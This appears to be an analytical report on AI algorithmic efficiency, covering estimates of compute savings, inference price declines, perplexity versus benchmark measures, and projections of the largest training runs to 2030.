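Chips, power, time and data limit how much raw compute a training run can use, but the model's abilities also depend on the methods and data used to build it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that efficiency improved 2- to 5-fold a year, which compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over five years.

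### The size of the shift

The efficiency gain, A, is the compute an old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute a new method needs to reach the same performance:

A = C_old / C_new

On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, a better method moves the curve to the left, and A measures how far. Suppose the curve is a straight line:

P = k × ln(C) + b

In the equation P = k ln(C) + b, P is performance, C is training compute, k is the slope and b sets the height of the line. If a better method raises b by Δb, a developer using the old method would have to multiply compute by e^(Δb/k) to match it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that k is 0.168 and that b rises by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. A model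 that took 6e25 FLOP with last year's methods would take about 1e25 with this year's.

This figure holds at every level of performance only if the old and new lines are parallel, which they may not be. Epoch AI cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The gain was 6.3-fold at 1e15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3e16 FLOP.

Measured efficiency gains also depend on which model is the reference, because developers differ in efficiency at any given time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Using Grok 4 to represent the old method would wrongly imply that efficiency rose 5-fold in a month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

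Measured algorithmic efficiency also depends on which training runs count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT and used 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of about 33-fold if only DistilBERT's run counts, but there is no gain if BERT's run counts too.

### Estimates from text prediction and benchmark scores

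The best-known estimate is in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, which measured the performance of language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI has used this pre-training figure in much of its later work. A recalculation with updated data gave a 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold.

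That study is now mainly useful as history, because it covers only pre-training and ends before reasoning models appeared. Its data also don't clearly show whether better methods or larger training runs improved a given model, because developers adopted both at the same time.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to separate them in three steps:

1. Ho and colleagues put models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on easier ones. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.
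2. They estimated the slope k within families of models that one developer had trained by the same recipe with different amounts of compute. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had enough data, with four models each.
3. They used k to subtract the effect of compute from each model's capability. The remainder is b, and its growth among the most capable models gave the figure of 0.297 a year.

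The second step is the weakest because it applies a slope estimated from twelve models, all from one company, to the whole industry. The Llama 2 slope implies a 4-fold gain a year, and the Llama 3.1 slope implies a 20-fold gain. The Llama 3.1 figure is higher because its slope is shallower. If extra compute adds less capability, better methods must explain more of the observed improvement.

Ho and colleagues also tried other approaches:

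| Approach | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6× | 1–50× |
| Main estimate with distilled models included | 5× | 2–40× |
| Slope taken from all models at once | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× | 2–400× |

The 2.7-fold estimate is probably too low. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, so a line fitted through all of them overstates the effect of compute by including some of the improvement that came from better methods. The 20-fold estimate comes from a regression that has the same problem as the 2024 study. The main estimate has the best design, but its range is so wide that it adds little precision.

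Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and on the central estimate slightly more than half of that came from better methods. The remaining 0.25 units correspond to compute growth of about 4.5-fold a year, close to the trend Epoch AI measures directly. This match doesn't help to choose between the slopes, because they all give broadly similar figures for compute growth.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker separately estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2- to 40-fold. Whitfill has criticised models in which efficiency depends only on the date, because they treat all developers as equally efficient at any given time. According to Epoch AI, he argued that this assumption could make the growth rate in one earlier paper as much as nine times too high.

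None of these estimates fully captures post-training. Epoch AI lists a roughly 10-fold gain from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks, but that was a single jump, not an annual rate. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3-fold a year for post-training, with no supporting reasoning. Anson Ho guesses 10-fold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

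Post-training also makes it harder to separate algorithmic efficiency (A) from compute (C). Most public compute estimates leave out post-training, so improvements from using more compute for reinforcement learning look like better efficiency. A forecaster who estimates A from such data and then includes growing post-training compute in C counts part of the same growth twice.

### Catching up with an existing model

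Matching an existing model is easier than building the most capable model yet. A developer trying to catch up can train on the leading model's outputs and copy its published methods, and already knows that the goal is achievable. Anyone with compute estimates and benchmark scores can measure how fast developers catch up.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure at the frontier. To know how much newer methods have contributed to today's best models, researchers would need to train a model with old methods and enormous amounts of compute, which no one has done. They usually train small models instead and extrapolate.

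Epoch AI's list of estimates includes an analysis of catching up between 2023 and 2025. Its author combined Epoch's compute estimates with scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, each an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, the author took the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less training compute than any before. A line through those models gave the annual fall in compute for that level. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year. An average that gave some levels more weight, at the author's discretion, was almost 60-fold.

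Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are consistent with rates of this size. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. A tenfold reduction in that time is equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold per year.

A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used large amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach a capability level, progress looks very fast when an efficient model matches it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, matched Grok 3 about a week later with much less estimated compute, but methods had not improved that much in a week.

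When the author reran the analysis without either model, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Compute had also fallen quickly at levels that involved neither model. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong but still thought the method unreliable, because the rates for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models get part of their score by using extra compute when they answer.

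The author and the critic ended up with fairly close predictions for the year to September 2026. The author predicted a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. Both thought 3-fold was too low for catching up. The 16-fold median is a reasonable rough figure for catching up, but the 60-fold average depends too much on the choice of weights.

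Neither belongs in the formula for the effective compute of the largest run, because that run has no stronger model to copy. The error from including either would compound quickly. Over four years, a 3-fold annual gain becomes 81-fold, a 6-fold annual gain about 1,300-fold, and a 16-fold annual gain about 65,000-fold.

### Why prices fall faster

The price of using AI has also fallen quickly. David Roodman and Luke Emberson found in a September 2026 report for Epoch AI that the cost of a fixed level of performance had dropped about 47% a quarter over three years, according to Stewart's October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, the cost after a year is 0.53^4, or about 8%, of the original, a fall of about 13-fold.

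This price depends on how much computation an answer takes, what the hardware costs, how fully the seller uses it and how much profit the seller makes. Only the computation per answer reflects algorithmic efficiency, and it can improve while training efficiency gets worse. For example, a developer can train a small model on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Training then takes more compute than necessary for that level of performance, but the model uses less compute per answer.

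Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the technical part. They collected per-token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. Their main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table shows the factor by which the price of achieving a fixed score fell each year.

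| Models and adjustment | GPQA Diamond (science) | OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2× | 3.3× |

Any company can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices of closed models can also fall because their owners accept smaller margins, and this probably explains much of the difference in mathematics. For the last row, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year.

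That leaves about 3-fold a year from using less computation per answer, with 90% intervals running from roughly 1.4 to 8. The result matches the 2024 figure for pre-training but doesn't confirm it, because the two measure different quantities.

The rate also varies with the level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of science scores, but only 1.7-fold for those in the lowest.

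The hardware adjustment may be too small for more recent prices. Each unit of 8-bit computing power did about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, based on Li's growth figures for inference capacity. Dividing Roodman and Emberson's 13-fold figure by 1.8, and by 1.4 to account for hardware getting 30% cheaper, leaves about 5-fold. This correction is rough because the estimates cover different workloads and periods, and the remainder still includes changes in profit margins.

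### Predicting text or passing tests

Measuring efficiency also requires a measure of performance, and the leading developers disagree about which to use. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it hasn't seen. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, the prediction error that scaling laws forecast. Pachocki argues that most AI methods draw on abilities a model gains by learning to predict a very large body of data, and that progress in prediction is therefore what to track.

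He also suggested using the measure for safety. Developers could agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and hold back at each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss has an advantage over raw compute here because it reflects better pre-training methods as well as larger runs.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

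Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). In the same report, Kaplan also objects that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and that a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries greater risks of misbehaviour.

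The first objection matters most for measuring efficiency. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, o3 is 0.74 units above GPT-4o, which is equivalent to about an 80-fold increase in training compute at the average slope from the Llama families. Some of that improvement came from compute spent on reinforcement learning and on longer reasoning during use, so the efficiency gain was smaller than 80-fold. Measured by loss, however, OpenAI's methods seem to have made no progress between the two models.

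OpenAI's published curve shows the same gap over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pre-training changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A loss-based estimate of efficiency improvement would therefore have been too low for those years, and it might now be rising.

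Loss is also hard to compare between companies because it varies with the test data and the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared only in shape, not in height. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that even OpenAI's own curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

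Benchmark scores include the effects of post-training, but they depend on which tests are included. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's general capability index, 170 on its mathematics version and 164 on its software engineering version, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Developers can also tune models to well-known tests. When Ho and colleagues checked for this, they estimated that models were 0.12 units more capable on benchmarks that developers publicise than on others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but at their average slope of capability against compute, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling compute.

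Loss is the better measure for comparing pre-training methods within one company. A broad set of benchmarks is better for comparing finished models, if the compute figures include post-training.

### Which rate to use

For the largest runs, the most defensible range for algorithmic efficiency gains is 3- to 6-fold a year. This range covers two estimates from text prediction and benchmarks, and excludes the extra gains from copying stronger models. Ten-fold is plausible as a high case.

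| Gain per year | Source | What falls | What it can be used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | The 2024 study | Pre-training compute for a fixed ability to predict text | Effective compute from pre-training; a cautious case for whole runs |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed benchmark capability, measured at the frontier | A central case for the largest runs |
| 10× | Anson Ho's guess, in Epoch AI's newsletter | All training compute, including post-training | A high case for the largest runs |
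| 16× (median) to 60× (weighted average) | The catching-up analysis of 2023–2025 | Training compute needed to match an existing model | How soon developers with less compute can follow |
| 3× | Gundlach and colleagues | Computation needed for an answer of fixed quality | How much work existing chips can do |
| 5–10× | Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a fixed benchmark score, 2024–2025 | What customers pay |
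| 13× | Roodman and Emberson | Cost of a fixed level of performance, over the three years to 2026 | What customers pay |

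## Why efficiency gains depend on compute

Multiplying separate trends for efficiency and compute, as in E = A × C, assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. This assumption is doubtful because some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger runs, and because researchers need compute to find improvements.

### Savings that grow with scale

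A scale-dependent improvement is a change in method whose saving grows with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tests how much of the progress in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from these improvements.

The first experiment swapped single components of a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters for older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components tested were the activation function, the way the model encodes word order, normalisation (which keeps the model's internal numbers in a steady range), the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters). Each swap changed the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped. The separate factors for four of the changes multiply to 3.55, but the four changes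 together made a difference of only a factor of 1.33.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained whole designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. A transformer with 2017-style components improved with compute at nearly the same rate as a modern one. The LSTM fell further behind as runs grew, needing 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

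This saving grows with compute because the transformer's fitted loss curve is steeper than the LSTM's. The part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is proportional to C^0.39, so the saving grows about 2.4-fold whenever the transformer's compute grows tenfold.

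The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and data. Under a rule from a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and others, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. The Chinchilla rule increases both about threefold. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the Kaplan rule. They assumed that the Chinchilla scaling law was correct and did not run experiments on this. The waste is small at the scales Kaplan tested and grows at larger scales.

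They then combined the results for a run of 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares in the last column are calculated from the logarithms of the gains.

| Change | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
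| All changes | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. At 1e16 FLOP, the same methods might together have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20.

### How far to trust the 88%

The largest LSTM runs used roughly 1e17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure comes from extending a straight line across five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the slope can change it greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The two algorithmic changes still made up most of the total in every case.

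Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the degree of scale dependence could change with scale. Researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap between them. The reconstructed gain is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study of language models. Better data could explain part of the difference, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

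The growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs is well supported within the range of the experiments, but the 88% figure is much less certain. It also covers two changes that every leading developer had made by 2023, so we can't infer from it whether newer improvements depend as much on scale.

The evidence on newer methods is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 1e22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 1e20 FLOP. Reinforcement learning probably needs a fairly capable starting model, because a model that almost never solves a problem has few successes to learn from. Filtering out poor training data may help small runs but eventually hurt large ones.

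### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of two at 1e24 FLOP, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. The efficiency multiplier A is then a function of compute, A(C), and effective compute is E = A(C) × C.

| Training compute, C | Saving, A(C) | Effective compute, E |
|---|---|---|
| 1e24 | 2× | 2e24 |
| 1e25 | 4× | 4e25 |
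| 1e26 | 8× | 8e26 |

If the largest run grows tenfold a year, measured efficiency doubles every year, even though nobody has discovered anything new. If compute growth slows to threefold a year, efficiency grows only 1.4-fold a year and effective compute about 4.2-fold. A forecaster who still assumed that efficiency doubles every year would predict 6-fold annual growth in effective compute and, after four years, overestimate it by a factor of about 4.

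Measured efficiency gains also depend on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built the same way. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, over which the saving is fixed at twofold.

### The compute behind new methods

Even improvements that work equally well at every scale take experiments to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

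Individual discoveries can take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer paper used about 4e19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

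About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, compute per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that trend continued, the median would reach 1e24 FLOP in 2028.

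These figures understate how much compute research takes, because papers rarely report failed experiments and many leave full-scale testing to others. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many methods that look good in small runs but stop working in large ones. Small experiments also contributed to the errors in the Kaplan rule, which led developers who followed it to train models that were too large for their data.

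The reverse mistake is to reject a method that helps only at scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. The transformer's advantage was easier to spot because, by Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 compute levels. Developers can therefore find some improvements without frontier-sized experiments, but they will probably miss others and adopt some methods that fail at scale.

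### Can better researchers replace experiments?

If researchers can choose experiments more carefully, they may need fewer of them. Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute in this way with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies raise their ratio of compute to staff by σ%. If σ is above 1, more research labour can largely make up for scarce compute. If σ is near 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve little without more compute for experiments.

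Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they measured experiments by raw compute, σ was 2.58. When they measured them by how many frontier-sized runs that compute could support, a number that falls as frontier runs grow, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0. The estimate therefore depends entirely on whether useful experiments must grow as frontier runs do.

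We can't settle that from the data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. The exact fraction has little effect on the estimate, but holding it constant has a large one because it implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

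*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight research problems. Each participant designed experiments, and the same coding agent ran them on one H100 for up to 40 hours. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically reached the same score in less than half the chip time.

This multiplier has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025. Models' final scores, regardless of compute used, have doubled only every 14.6 months. Good judgement can reduce the number of experiments needed on small problems, but the tasks were too small to test whether it can also identify methods that work only in runs millions of times larger.

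Extra compute doesn't help a researcher who designs poor experiments, either. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a coding agent repeated eight research tasks on H100s instead of slower chips, and an automated reviewer's average score for its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. Agents' judgement has improved quickly since that test in May. As it improves further, compute is more likely to become the scarcer input.

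### What a compute slowdown would do

If training compute grew more slowly, existing scale-dependent methods would yield smaller efficiency gains. If developers also had less compute for experiments, they would find fewer new methods. Forethought roughly estimates the first effect using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, or about 3.5-fold a year. With compute fixed at 1e18 FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, with nearly all of the gain coming from the switch to transformers.

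Gains from better data may be less sensitive to a slowdown in compute growth. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent methods did.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that scale dependence matters less when companies measure progress over short periods. His argument concerns whether AI could rapidly improve its own software on fixed hardware, but it applies to any forecast of A. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates it with invented numbers:

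1. A company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026.
2. With the 2025 methods, matching the 2026 model would take 1e26 FLOP. The usual measure of the gain is 1e26 / 3e25, or about 3.3-fold.
3. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 1e25 FLOP. Matching that model with the 2025 methods would take 2.5e25 FLOP, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

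The yearly comparison inflates the gain only modestly because both years' methods already include the transformer and every other older improvement. Only the newest methods benefit from the extra scale, which is just one year's growth.

This is a good reply to anyone who applies the 88% directly to current progress. But "slightly" understates the effect on a long forecast, since efficiency would grow about 120-fold over four years at 3.3-fold a year, and 39-fold at 2.5-fold a year. The inflation could also be larger than in the example. If the new methods scaled as steeply as the transformer did against the LSTM, tripling compute would raise their saving about 1.5-fold, and a measured gain of 3.3-fold would shrink to about 2.2-fold at fixed compute. Companies could resolve the question by publishing the comparison in step 3.

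The reply also covers only how well new methods work, not how many of them researchers would find with fewer experiments. The 3.3-fold rate is right for forecasts of effective compute as long as compute keeps tripling. If compute growth slows, forecasts should use a lower efficiency rate too.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had limited access to advanced chips because of US export controls. Its DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows how far a developer can make up for limited chips with better methods. According to Josephson, the final run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a less powerful relative of the H100. Llama 3.1 405B, a comparable model released five months earlier, had taken 11 times as many chip-hours.

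DeepSeek saved compute with a mixture-of-experts design, a form of attention that needs less memory, and lower-precision arithmetic. The comparison with Llama 3.1 probably overstates how much these methods save, because Llama 3.1 was relatively inefficient for its time. It also leaves out DeepSeek's experiments.

DeepSeek also didn't have to discover most of its methods. It had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and other organisations had paid for the experiments behind the rest. DeepSeek's true share may be lower, since developers tend to cite their own work. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale, so a developer with far less compute would have gained less from them. DeepSeek-V3 shows that a constrained developer can match an existing model with about a tenth of the chip time, but it doesn't show that such a developer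 could take the lead.

### Who benefits

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets every developer get more from the same budget, so those with the largest budgets can reach new capabilities first and stay ahead while smaller developers catch up with earlier models.

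Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone gets the same efficiency gains. Improvements that work better at larger scale give the largest developers a further advantage. In the invented example above, a developer with 1e26 FLOP starts with 100 times the compute of one with 1e24 and has 400 times as much effective compute after both adopt the new method.

The leaders' advantage shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Classifiers could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more compute barely helped the leaders, and further efficiency gains mainly helped everyone else catch up.

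## Projected size of the largest training runs to 2030

GPT-6 Astra, the largest known training run, took just under 1e27 FLOP and came out in September 2026. The end of 2030 is about four and a third years later. Three growth rates, each with some basis in recent data, lead to very different runs by then:

- At 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Juniewicz and You found new chip capacity growing, the largest run reaches about 5e28 FLOP.
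- At 4-fold, the rate at which OpenAI's total computing power grew in 2024 and 2025, it reaches about 4e29.
- At 5-fold, Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models since 2020, it reaches about 1e30.

The table below shows what each run would need if it lasted 120 days at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. Each H100-equivalent would then perform about 8.3e21 FLOP.

| | 2.5× a year | 4× a year | 5× a year |
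|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, end of 2030 | 5e28 | 4e29 | 1e30 |
| H100-equivalents | 6 million | 48 million | 120 million |
| Facility power | 2.5 GW | 20 GW | 50 GW |
| Cost of the cluster | $30–60 billion | $250–500 billion | $0.6–1.2 trillion |
| Concentration, if chip sales keep growing 2.5× a year | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Concentration, if spending on chips stays at its 2026 level | 1–2% | 10–14% | 25–35% |

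The power figures are based on Colossus 2, which needs about 1,180 watts per H100-equivalent including cooling, and on efficiency improving 1.3-fold a year. The cost figures start from the same site's roughly $32,000 per H100-equivalent and fall as chips improve. The lower cost in each range uses Epoch AI's latest figure for growth in chip performance per dollar, 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The higher cost uses the slower 1.3-fold rate between Nvidia's H100 and B200.

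All of these numbers could easily be off by a factor of 2. Each of Astra's chips did about half the work the table assumes, and at that rate every path would need twice the chips, power and money. A run of 8.6 months, about the longest that makes sense, would need a little under half of what the table shows. Chip efficiency matters even more for power. In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that 5e28 FLOP would take 10 GW of Nvidia's GB200 chips, running for 100 days at 30% utilisation. The table's 2.5 GW depends mostly on chips becoming more efficient by 2030.

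The slowest path looks undemanding. Its cluster would cost about as much as SpaceXAI had already put into Colossus 2 by June 2026, and would draw slightly less power than Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin. To train one model, the 4-fold path would need nearly as much power as all 99 sites in Epoch's database use now, and the 5-fold path would need more than twice that.

The row that assumes growing chip sales is too high to rely on. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 2.3 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. Even at 2030 efficiency, they would draw nearly 1,000 GW, while US power stations have a total capacity of about 1,200 GW. The actual supply of chips will therefore probably fall between the last two rows.

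None of this has to stop growth before 2028. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects the Wisconsin site to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs each month by the end of 2027. Over four months that is about 1.8e28 FLOP, twice what even the 5-fold path requires at that date. Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, could do about 3e28 FLOP in 120 days. A developer that gave the whole site to one run could stay on the 5-fold path until the autumn of 2028.

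### Epoch's forecast of 2e29 FLOP

Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Such a model would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write passable paragraphs and little more. Starting from Astra, training compute has to grow about 3.4-fold a year to get there. The study estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

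| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus (1–5 GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across several sites (2–45 GW) | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Epoch ranked power as the constraint likely to limit training runs first, followed by chip manufacturing. Its estimated range for the largest training run that data would allow starts lower than the range for chips, but ends 40 times higher.

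Epoch estimated what was feasible for suppliers to provide, and left open whether any developer would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars involved. On the assumptions used above, a 2e29 FLOP training run would require about 24 million H100-equivalents, 10 GW of power and $130 to $240 billion.

Epoch AI's later *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) did forecast spending. In its median scenario, investment in the largest cluster grows about 3-fold a year and reaches $200 billion by 2030. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, companies finish the clusters already under construction, and investment levels off at $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and pay for a $1 trillion cluster. These sums cover only computing hardware, but the conservative, median and aggressive figures line up fairly well with the 2.5-fold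 path, the 2e29 forecast and the 5-fold path, respectively. Epoch lowered its initial investment assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that all the projected runs together would need an unreasonably large amount of electricity in 2030.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected the supply of AI chips and how the leading developer would use them. Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, with chips becoming 1.35 times as efficient and factories making 1.65 times as many. He also expected the leading developer's share of that stock to grow 1.5-fold a year. Together, these rates give 3.4-fold annual growth in that developer's computing power, or about 40-fold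 between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027.

The forecast has been close for the leading developer but too low for most other things. The forecast column's chip counts for the leading developer come from applying Dean's growth rate to his estimate that OpenAI had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 21 million |
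| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 57 million, if sales stayed on trend |
| AI data centre spending in 2026 | $600 billion | approaching $1 trillion |
| Leader's chips, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| Leader's chips, end of 2026 | 5.3 million | about 6 million |
| Leader's annualised revenue | $50 billion by the end of 2026 | $65 billion by the end of July |

Dean expected 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. If sales stay on trend, the world will pass that number around August. The world will therefore probably have about 40% more chips in early 2027 than the scenario assumed.

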